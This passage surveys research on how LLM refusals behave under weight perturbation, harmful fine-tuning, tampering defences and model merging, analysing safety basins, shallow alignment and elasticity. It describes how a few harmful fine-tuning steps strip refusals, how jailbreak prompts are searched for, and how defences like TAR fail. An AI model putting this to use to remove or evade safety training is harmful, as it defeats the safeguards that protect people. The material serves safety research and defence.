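A perturbation of half a layer's length is very large. If the entries of a weight matrix are typically 0.02 in size, the noise at α = 0.5 is typically 0.01 per entry. For an input with no special relation to the matrix, the layer returns its normal output plus a random error about half as large, and every later layer adds another error. Peng and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because the models were completely broken beyond it.

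The fine-tuning run described in *RAFT* moved the weights by about 5% of their length. That is one step on Peng's grid, so the curves have only one or two points on each side of the original weights at sizes typical of fine-tuning. They show that noise must be much larger than such an update to destroy refusals, but they are too coarse to show fine detail close to the original weights.

### One score for the whole curve

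To compare models, Peng and colleagues reduced each curve to a single score, which they call VISAGE. With S in percent, it is

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)] for α spread evenly over −0.5 to 0.5, using only points where S(α) < 100.

A high score means that noisy copies of the model still refuse most requests. The team averaged over three random directions because, with Llama-2, the result was already close to the average over eight.

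| Model | Harmful compliance on 520 requests, no noise | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.38% | 90.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.19% | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.0 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.4 |

All four models complied with less than 3% of the full AdvBench list, and the two Llama models differed by a single request. Their VISAGE scores, however, spanned 13 points across the four models. VISAGE can therefore distinguish models that look almost equally safe on a normal refusal test.

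Reporting the score to one decimal place overstates its precision. Peng and colleagues give Vicuna 77.4 in one table and 73.3 in another, a difference about as large as the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. The condition S(α) < 100 can also inflate the score. If a model refuses everything up to |α| = 0.25 and complies with everything beyond, the formula, read literally, drops the outer half of the curve and gives the model a perfect 100, the same as a model that refuses everything across the whole range. The score therefore measures the depth of the basin better than its width, and Peng and colleagues suggest a separate measure of width as future work.

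The score also depends on the system prompt. An earlier Mistral version, v0.1, scored 74.1 with its default prompt, 20.8 with none and 85.7 with the long safety prompt written for Llama-2. Without a system prompt, some noisy copies of Vicuna refused more harmful requests than the original. A safety basin therefore depends on both the model and its system prompt, and a test under one prompt may be a poor guide to results under another.

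Peng and colleagues also propose using VISAGE to predict how well a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning. Their evidence is a comparison of two models, neither of which was safe after training on ten harmful examples. Llama-2 then complied with 85% of the 520 requests, and Vicuna, which had the lower VISAGE score, complied with 89%.

Bach and colleagues provide a better test, with 100 random directions and newer models. Qwen2.5-7B had a VISAGE score of 78.5, and Llama-3.1-8B had a score of 67.7. The team then fine-tuned both models on 3,000 harmless instruction-following examples chosen at random. Harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama, so the model with the higher VISAGE score ended up less safe. But the two scores may not be comparable, because the team set the range of α separately for each model.

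VISAGE seems more useful for following one model over time. In the same experiment, Qwen's score fell by 21.5 points while its compliance rose by only 10.6, and Llama's score fell by 14.9 points while its compliance rose by 6.6. The noisy copies lost more of their refusals than the models themselves did, so harmless fine-tuning had made both models less robust to further noise, which an ordinary refusal test would not have shown.

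*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with noise over the original range of −0.5 to 0.5. After the paper's method for restoring safety was applied, compliance was close to zero without noise and rose more slowly as noise increased. The basin therefore also appears in newer models of about the same size as the original four.

### Larger models

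Chen and colleagues, whose noise curves for Qwen2.5-7B appeared in the previous section, tested models with up to 32 billion weights. In an early version of their paper, *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), they describe pretraining as creating a wide basin of basic abilities, and later training as creating smaller basins within it for maths, coding and safety. On this view, noise can push a model out of its safety basin while it still writes fluent text.

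Larger models had wider basins. Chen and colleagues found no basin in a model with 0.5 billion weights, and the basin at 32 billion was nearly twice as wide as at 7 billion. Peng and colleagues had also found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 than in the 7-billion one. Other factors also matter, since Mistral had a smaller safety basin than the Llama and Qwen models.

Each of Chen's curves follows only one random direction, so the exact widths of the basins are uncertain. One direction is probably enough to show that a basin exists, because the average was similar across directions in Peng's test of Llama-2. All these models are also dense, so the curves don't show how much switching between experts would affect refusals in a mixture-of-experts model.

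### What "90% of directions" covers

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of all random directions leave the model's refusal score exactly unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.01, and that more than 65% do at σ = 0.02.

In the first claim, 90% is the share of random perturbations that do no measurable harm, and 99% is the confidence level for the estimate of that share. Sampling error is not a serious concern because Chen and colleagues used a sample of 100,000. At that size, an observed share of about 90.2% is enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the true share exceeds 90%.

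Up to one random perturbation in ten may change the score, and the statement doesn't limit the size of that change. It also applies to only one model and one list of requests. Most importantly, it covers only random directions, which are almost always nearly perpendicular to the update from a given training run. *AsFT* (2025) reports that the safety basin is much narrower along the directions that harmful training takes.

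The noise levels in the claim are also hard to reconcile with Chen's curves, where the safety score was completely flat only up to 0.001 and the coding score had dropped to zero by 0.006. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, then σ = 0.01 is 50% of that size, and Peng's copies of Llama-2 wrote gibberish at that relative noise level. It would be strange if nine in ten such copies refused exactly as before. Unless the claim and the curves use different units, it is safer to rely on the curves. They still support the conclusion that random noise at the 0.001 level, comparable in size to ordinary fine-tuning, does not affect refusals.

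### Compliance or broken text?

Keyword scoring could produce a false edge, because a badly damaged model writes no refusal phrases and a keyword search would count its gibberish as compliance. This happened at the ends of Peng's curves, α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, where Llama-2 answered both a simple arithmetic question and a request for a virus-writing tutorial with disconnected words.

Closer to the centre, the loss of refusals looks real. At α = −0.25, Llama-2 solved the arithmetic problem and also started to write the virus tutorial. Peng and colleagues checked fluency more broadly with 80 everyday prompts, using perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity stayed low until |α| exceeded 0.4. The basin still appeared when they replaced the keyword search with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, and when they tried a second set of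 harmful requests based on companies' usage policies.

These checks make it unlikely that the basin is just an artefact of the scoring, but they leave its exact edge in doubt. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity, and the everyday prompts don't show whether the replies to harmful requests were useful. The virus tutorial, for example, began by advising the reader to find out what the person or organisation they were helping needed, which is fluent but poses little danger. A judge that labelled replies only by the content they deliver might place the edge further out.

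The same direction had a different effect with the opposite sign. At α = 0.25, Llama-2 still refused to write the tutorial, but it failed the arithmetic problem and said the question wasn't clear. Two replies are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate that a model with noise added to its weights may pass a refusal test after losing some of its ability to reason.

### Behaviour other than refusal

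Most noise experiments that test more than refusal measure abilities. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2 on exam questions in algebra, American history and foreign policy. The scores changed gradually, with a different curve for each subject, and the algebra score was highest at α = 0.2 rather than at the original weights.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, with a noise level of 0.005 per weight. Larger models had a larger share of copies that beat the original on a given reasoning task. They then compared 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. Copies that gained the most on one task tended to get worse at others, and this specialisation also increased with model size.

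This is compatible with Chen's finding that larger models have wider basins, because a model's neighbours can all remain competent and still differ in what they do best. A refusal test is poorly suited to finding such differences. If the original model refuses almost all harmful requests, its neighbours can't do noticeably better, and the test can't distinguish between those that do equally well.

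Gan and Isola suggest that large models are surrounded by specialists, which random noise can find. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt that explanation. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, they selected the 50 best noisy copies of the chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and took a majority vote on each answer, which raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Accuracy was 90.7% when they left the weights unchanged and instead added a fixed random number to each token's score, using different numbers for each voter. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from varying the answers, selecting the better voters and taking a majority vote, none of which requires specialists among the nearby weights.

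Dufour and colleagues show mathematically that, to first order, small weight noise acts through the shifts it causes in the token scores. This fits the logit-margin explanation for the safety basin's flat floor, but the connection is an inference because they didn't test refusals.

None of these experiments tested whether a noisy copy lies under pressure or volunteers hostile opinions. The margin explanation suggests that these behaviours would be as stable as refusal only if their margins were as large. When a model is nearly undecided between an honest answer and a convenient one, a little noise could change its answer. Random noise pushes some answers towards honesty and others away from it, so many answers could change while the overall rate of lying stays about the same. An average honesty score could easily miss these changes, so testing for them would require comparing answers prompt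 by prompt.

### Jailbreaks on noisy copies

Refusals can be unstable even well inside the basin if the prompt is close to the boundary between refusing and answering. Peng and colleagues showed this with jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection of prompts that had bypassed particular models' refusals. Two automated methods had produced these prompts by trying many variations until the target model complied. Four of the six prompts for Llama-2 worked in Peng's setup, but the success rate was much lower on slightly perturbed copies of the model. The same happened with Vicuna.

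Margins offer a plausible explanation. Suppose noise shifts the refusal margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary harmful request with a margin of 4 is eight standard deviations from the boundary, so the noise will almost never change the reply. A jailbreak that pushes the margin just past the boundary, to −0.1, fails on about 42% of noisy copies. Real jailbreaks may be more fragile, because they often have to steer several tokens in a row and the search that found them fitted them to one exact set of weights.

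This doesn't show that noisy copies are safer, because Peng and colleagues began with prompts chosen for their success against the original model. The experiment could therefore show many successes turning into failures but hardly any of the reverse. Prompts that the original resists may work on a copy. Peng and colleagues mention adding noise before each reply as a simple defence, but note that attackers could respond by searching for prompts that work on the original and several noisy copies at once. To find out whether a particular copy resists jailbreaks, a tester has to repeat the search for successful prompts on that copy.

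## Sensitivity in particular directions and the loss of safety training

A safety basin can be wide in almost every direction, yet safety can still drop sharply close to the original weights in one particular direction. Random noise almost always misses this drop because it is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Training can reach it within a few steps because it follows a gradient.

### The worst direction

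Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in which to perturb the weights of three chat models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They kept the perturbation the same length as their random noise and used an optimiser to choose its direction. The resulting curves have no flat section where small perturbations leave the scores unchanged. At the smallest perturbation plotted, the scores for safety, maths, coding and general knowledge had already dropped as far as they could, so the curves coincide.

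A model in that state is too broken to be useful for any task, harmful or not, so it isn't dangerous. The curves also don't show how close the original model is to the cliff. If the steps were the same size as in the noise experiment (0.0005 per weight), the smallest perturbation of Qwen2.5-7B had a length of about 42, roughly 600 times the 0.071 of the harmful fine-tuning run on the same model.

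Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Adding random noise of length 113 to the weights raised the model's loss on its original kind of text from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning it on other web text moved the weights only 1.1 but raised the loss to 4.90. Chen and colleagues suggest that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, but these figures suggest that fine-tuning can do more damage than noise of the same length.

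### Three directions from fine-tuning

The effect of real fine-tuning falls somewhere between that of random noise and the worst case. To find out where, Chen and colleagues took three updates to Qwen2.5-7B, scaled each to the same length as the noise, and measured the model at points along each update.

The first update leads to a later official version of the same model and represents training on data similar to the original. Its curve looked much like the one for random noise, with safety intact inside the basin. The second update came from one pass through Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions, and its basin was narrower with steeper sides. The third came from ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench examples. Refusals collapsed quickly along this direction, while maths, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as under noise. According to Chen and colleagues, the model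 had quickly learned to begin its replies with "Sure, here is".

Because of the stretching, these curves describe directions rather than finished models. The Alpaca run moved the weights by 3.14, so that change has to be multiplied by 80, in a straight line, to reach the basin's reported size of 251. For the harmful run the factor is about 3,500. Maths scores hold up even at that distance, which suggests that the harmful direction has little to do with the weights that maths depends on.

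A distance below 251 doesn't by itself show that a model still refuses. Chen and colleagues list all their fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B as lying within the basin because they moved less than that, but by the same measure even the base model, 26 away, would lie inside it.

### Along and across the alignment direction

Another direction to test is the one from a base model's weights to its chat version's weights, d = θ_chat − θ_base, which *AsFT* calls the alignment direction. The paper compares how far a chat model can move before it stops being safe, first along this direction and then along a harmful fine-tuning update.

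| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along a harmful update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

In Llama-2-7B, the harmful updates were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. The table supports the claim that safety falls much faster along the particular direction harmful training takes than along the alignment direction. *AsFT* concludes more broadly that moving perpendicular to the alignment direction is what endangers safety. That goes too far, because nearly every random direction is also close to perpendicular to it, and random noise leaves refusals intact.

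*AsFT* uses this difference to constrain fine-tuning. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

L = L_task + λ · ‖ΔW_⊥‖²,

where ΔW_⊥ is the part of the weight change that does not lie along the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main test, Llama-2-7B learned to classify news articles from 1,000 examples, a tenth of which were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning it complied with 17.6% of harmful requests, and after constrained fine-tuning with 4.0%, at the same accuracy of 84.3%. When the task was maths word problems, compliance fell from 56% to 14.4% and accuracy rose slightly, from 23.8% to 26.0%. In Llama-3-8B the constraint lowered compliance from 73.6% to 15.2%, which is a large improvement but still far from safe.

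It is less clear why the constraint works. If the alignment direction is a single line in weight space, almost all of any update is perpendicular to it, so the penalty may help mainly by keeping updates short. *AsFT* also tested a penalty on movement along the alignment direction. It did not help, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because such a penalty barely limits an update's length. Some evidence suggests that the constraint does more than keep updates short. Lisa, an earlier method that also limits how far the weights drift, left compliance at 14.5% on average across different shares of harmful data, compared with 4.1% for the new constraint.

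### Safety mixed with general ability

If safety had its own directions in weight space, a developer could filter harmful changes out of an update and keep the useful ones. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, the researchers found the directions that account for most of the change from the base model to the chat model. They then fine-tuned the chat models on maths problems or unsafe conversations, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

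The directions captured about the same share of the unsafe update as of the maths update, whereas directions specific to safety should matter more for the unsafe one. Compared with random directions, they also led to a larger rise in maths accuracy after maths training and more harmful answers after unsafe training. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that the model is sensitive in these directions whatever it is learning.

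Next they trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data and tried to filter out the harm. Without the filter, training raised the maths accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 74% to 81%, and its harm score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. With the filter at a middle setting, the harm score was 1.60 and accuracy was 75%, so the filter removed much of the harm only by removing most of what the model had learned. A filter built from randomly chosen directions did no worse, with a harm score of 1.46 and an accuracy of 76%.

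They also looked for safety directions elsewhere, by comparing the main directions of different updates. The largest overlap was between harmful training and maths training, even though harmful training and alignment both affect refusals.

These results are compatible with the tolerances in *AsFT*, because a harmful update can follow a steep direction even if useful updates share much of the same space. The two papers differ more over whether the alignment direction is useful as a filter. Timing may explain part of this difference. *AsFT* applies its penalty during training, when the task can still be learned another way, while Ponkshe and colleagues remove components from a finished update. Their result is evidence against linear filters derived from known updates, but safety may still have a more complicated structure that such filters miss.

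### The removal of refusals since 2023

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on ten harmful examples raised the rate at which it complied with harmful requests from 1.8% to 88.8%. The result mattered because safety training took far more data and effort than removing it did.

Newer models still have this problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) against nine kinds of tampering. It scored replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack that lowered its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. The attack that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful exceeded that limit, cutting its accuracy on the general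 test from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers may have been of little practical use.

Larger models were not clearly better protected. In preliminary tests, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, similar to or higher than the values for their 8-billion-weight relatives. Chen and colleagues had argued that larger models should resist fine-tuning better because their basins are wider. A wider basin may still help against harmless updates, but these results suggest that it does little against deliberately harmful ones.

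Developers have also tried to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. The best-known attempt, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested it against 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The paper concluded that tamper resistance is tractable, but reported that the method was less reliable against some kinds of attack that differed from those used in training.

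Independent tests have been less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues found that the released TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But even before an attack, the TAR model's accuracy on the general test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues' results are not directly comparable with the original ones, because they measured refusals and the original tests concerned specific hazardous fields.

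They then rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied them to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Four of the seven left the average score on the two chat models within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability and still left most of the harmfulness in place.

Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, once the testers had tuned them for it. One, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the Llama-3-8B base model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. These defences may therefore protect against accidental contamination of training data, or make refusals harder to remove, but they can't guarantee that a determined user will fail to remove them. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands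 of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

### Why so little training is enough

One explanation for this fragility is that post-training changes the weights only slightly. The distance of 26 between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B is about 1.5% of the length of the weight vector, if a typical weight has a size of 0.02. Since a change that small installed the refusals, another small change could plausibly remove them. But this doesn't explain why an even smaller change is enough. The harmful run moved the weights about 1/370 as far as returning to the base model would. The near-zero cosines in *AsFT*, though from a different model, also suggest that harmful training doesn't move the weights back toward the base model.

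Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they call shallow alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers to 69% of those requests, but to only 2% to 16% when the researchers started its replies with a refusal phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could prevent most of these harmful answers just by making refusal openings more likely.

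Let q be the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, and h the probability that it turns harmful after any other opening. If replies that open with a refusal stay safe, then

P(harmful reply) ≈ (1 − q) · h.

Suppose a model refuses with probability q = 0.98 and, when it doesn't refuse, gives a harmful reply with probability h = 0.7. It gives a harmful reply 1.4% of the time, so it looks safe. If fine-tuning lowers q to 0.2, the rate rises to 56%, even though h has not changed. In a second model with h = 0.1, the same fall in q would raise the rate only to 8%. An ordinary refusal test hardly distinguishes the two models before fine-tuning, because both refuse almost everything.

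Measurements on real models fit this picture. Qi and colleagues found that chat models differ from their base models mainly in the first few token positions, and that starting a reply with the beginning of a harmful answer raised the chance of a harmful continuation from near zero to over 50%. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the largest changes were again in the first tokens. Fine-tuning was less damaging when they limited how far the probabilities of those tokens could shift, which is better evidence that changes in the first tokens play a causal role than the pattern alone.

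Ordinary safety training does little to make a model safe beyond the start of its reply. People writing training examples rarely write one that starts to answer a harmful request and then stops. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from ratings of its own replies, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized. Qi and colleagues added training examples that start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which often made models harder to jailbreak.

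*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead reached deeper into replies by training models in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies, its method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on pairs of good and bad replies did. The models also coped better when someone else had written a harmful start to their reply. In the formula, this is a reduction in h, which should make a fall in q less dangerous, but fine-tuning can also raise h.

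A third explanation says that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well amount to the same thing. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it gives priority to the larger dataset. When further training disturbs the model, their theory predicts that

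|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂ (up to a constant factor),

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets and Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how much worse the model fits each of them. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 100,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in a row, where the weaker one stretches further under the same force.

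The theory assumes that the model learns all the data together and that the datasets follow a particular statistical distribution. Real training happens in stages, and the most recent stage can have more influence than its size would suggest. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect reversion but is less useful for predicting how fast it will happen.

In experiments, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the others. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse, though sometimes by a tiny margin, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. These losses come from different texts, so the lower loss may be partly because the earlier version's text was easier to predict.

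In a second experiment, more directly relevant to lost refusals, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this holds generally, adding more safety data of the same kind could make a model score better on safety tests while making it more fragile. Bach and colleagues build on this account and suggest that the training examples that conflict most with the aligned model's predictions do the most to trigger reversion.

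Other results are harder to explain as a simple return to pretraining. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, six fine-tuning steps raised Llama-2's compliance to 88%, compared with 69% for its base model. Base models follow instructions poorly, which may account for part of the difference, but the fine-tuned model clearly did not just become the base model again. Hossain and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Tampered chat versions of Qwen3 were on average less harmful than tampered base versions, but the reverse was true for Llama 3.

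The evidence for shallow alignment seems strongest, because it identifies which tokens change and shows that protecting them helps. Shallow alignment mainly explains how a few steps of harmful training can undo refusals. Reversion may better explain why harmless training also tends to weaken refusals, since ordinary instruction data rarely contains them and does nothing to maintain them.

### Changed values or a lost habit

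If refusal depends mostly on how a reply begins, a model might lose it without changing how it classifies the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found two distinct directions in models' internal activity. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing how the model classified the request. A model may even refuse a request that it internally classifies as harmless.

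A model can also still detect harm while it is giving a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's reply partway through harmful text. The model's internal state at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as the reply went on. The state at the reply's ordinary tokens separated them much less clearly.

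This makes it plausible that a short fine-tuning run removes the habit of refusing but leaves the model's recognition of harm in place. Fine-tuning could also weaken both, since *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts suppress both the harmfulness and the refusal directions before the reply begins. Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region of internal activity for harmful prompts, and some harmful prompts overlapped more with maths problems than with another set of harmful prompts. The findings can both be right, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the strongest patterns of activity, and a direction can affect behaviour while accounting for only a small part of the total activity.

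Recognising harm is also different from having a value, since a fraudster can know that fraud hurts people and commit it anyway. If a model's values are whatever guides its conduct, then a model that recognises harm and helps anyway has changed its values, at least for those requests. If values are broader dispositions, we also need to know whether anything besides refusal has changed. A tester could check by giving the same model honesty tests and open questions before and after fine-tuning. Unchanged maths and coding scores don't help here, because they measure ability. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, shows that some fine-tuning changes more than refusals.

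Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, removed and restored safety training in four chat models. The most effective method of restoration made the models less useful, some models resisted change more than others, and repeated rounds left lasting traces. These results suggest that removing safety training may change more than a model's habit of refusing, since otherwise a little retraining might be expected to bring back the original model. But the loss of usefulness may come from the retraining itself, so it doesn't prove that the original fine-tuning had damaged anything deeper than the refusals.

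## Blending models that share an ancestor

Merging moves a model's weights towards those of another model, whereas fine-tuning moves them in a direction that depends on the training data. Merging needs no training, only arithmetic on the two sets of weights. People merge models to combine skills, such as one model's maths ability and another's medical knowledge, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either original. It may also pick up some of each original's tendency to refuse requests, or lack of that tendency.

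### Lines, task vectors and barriers

Interpolation between two models A and B of the same architecture gives

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. Merging more than two models usually involves task vectors. If θ₀ is the common parent and θ_i is a version that somebody has fine-tuned for task i, the task vector is the difference τ_i = θ_i − θ₀, and the merged model is

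θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

With two fine-tuned models and both coefficients at 0.5, the result is again the plain average of their weights. Task vectors also allow other operations, such as subtracting an unwanted skill or adding the difference between a chat model and its base model to a newer base model.

The loss barrier measures how much worse the blends get between two good models:

barrier = max over λ of L(θ(λ)) − max( L(θ_A), L(θ_B) ),

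where L is the loss on some dataset. Two models with a barrier close to zero are linearly mode connected.

Models with a shared parent usually have a low barrier, and independently trained models usually have a high one. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound that helps to explain this. If the slope of the loss changes by at most β per unit of distance, then

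L( (θ_A + θ_B)/2 ) ≤ ½( L(θ_A) + L(θ_B) ) + (β/8)·‖θ_A − θ_B‖².

The last term of the bound grows with the square of the distance between the models. Suppose two fine-tuning runs start from the same parent and move in perpendicular directions, each ending 3.14 away, which is how far the Alpaca run moved Qwen2.5-7B. The last term is then about 2.5β. For two independently trained models with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1,700, it is about 720,000β. Nobody knows β for a large model, so the bound explains the general pattern but can't predict how a particular merge will turn out.

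Independent training also leaves the neurons in an arbitrary order, so averaging mixes neurons that have unrelated functions. Fine-tuning mostly keeps the parent's order. Reordering one model's neurons to match the other's can remove the loss barrier between independently trained networks, though early demonstrations needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual.

A shared starting point isn't always enough for averaging to work. The copies that Kwok and colleagues perturbed early in training ended up with barriers between them. Averaging today's fine-tuned models usually works because they separate only after a long pretraining run.

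### Whether values move gradually along the line

A low barrier shows only that the blends do well on the data used to compute the loss. Researchers have to test blends along the line to find out how they respond to harmful requests.

In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested blends along the line from the base model Llama-2-7B to its chat version. They used both the chat template and plain text, to check that the difference in safety didn't just come from the format. With the template, harmful compliance stayed low for some distance around the chat model.

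A more recent test on newer models gave different results. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) mainly studied overconfidence, which is much worse in chat models than in base models and which blending reduces. They also ran two safety tests, ToxiGen and WMDP, on nine blends each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A higher score is safer on ToxiGen, a dataset built for detecting hate speech, while a lower score is safer on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge.

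| Share of chat model (λ) | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The chat models lose most of their advantage on ToxiGen when their weights move a tenth of the way to the base model's, from λ = 1 to 0.9. Gemma loses 28 points, about two thirds of its total drop, and Qwen falls below its base model. Hu and colleagues tested no blends between these two values, so the score may drop suddenly or fall steeply all the way. Gemma's base model and the three blends nearest it all score 43.2, which looks more like a floor in the scoring than a steady level of toxicity.

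These results are compatible with those for Llama-2, because the models are different and ToxiGen doesn't count refusals of harmful requests. They also show that different behaviours can change at very different rates along the same line. Gemma's score for following instructions rose from 19% for the base model to 48% halfway and 76% at λ = 0.9, close to the chat model's 77%. But the blend at 0.9 scored far worse than the chat model on ToxiGen.

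Going beyond the chat model did not strengthen its alignment either. When Hu and colleagues raised λ above 1, performance fell on every kind of test, and the instruction-following score dropped from 75% at λ = 1.1 to 10% at λ = 2.

Behaviour can also change sharply midway between two models. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, blended the chat version of Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The internal activity at the token that opens the reasoning changed smoothly, and its main component had a correlation of 0.974 with the mixing weight λ. But the share of answers with long reasoning rose from 0% at λ = 0.3 to 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

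This pattern would appear if the gap between the logits for starting to reason and for answering directly changed steadily with λ and crossed zero near the middle. The crossing point seems to depend on the prompt, because at λ = 0.5 the share was 83% on school maths problems and 50% on one set of competition problems. Whether a model refuses is also determined at the start of its reply, so refusal may switch over a similarly short range of λ, although Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

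### Blends that are less safe than both parents

Hu and colleagues argue that a blend of a base model and a chat model is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", but their own results contradict this. All nine Qwen blends score below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma blends show more hazardous knowledge on WMDP than either parent, as do the Qwen blends from λ = 0.4 upwards. The differences are small and reported without error margins, so some may be noise, but they don't support a guarantee.

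The claim doesn't follow from continuity either. A continuous curve takes every value between those of its endpoints, but it can also rise above both or dip below both. Staying between them requires a further property, such as rising or falling all the way.

The paper's main finding is also an example of a blend scoring outside the range of its parents. On a hard knowledge test, the Gemma base model scored 42.4% and the chat model 39.8%, while the blend at λ = 0.4 scored 44.3%. WMDP also tests knowledge, so the rise in hazardous knowledge may be the same improvement measured with different questions.

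In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect of this kind in image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks independently, matched up their neurons and blended each pair. A blend with a 10% share of the other network was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the nearer parent. Moving the same distance in a random direction brought no gain, so the gain seems to depend on moving towards another trained network. Because it appears near both parents, a blend can be more accurate than the better one. The experiment measured only accuracy on images, but it is further evidence that a blend's score can fall outside the range between its parents' scores.

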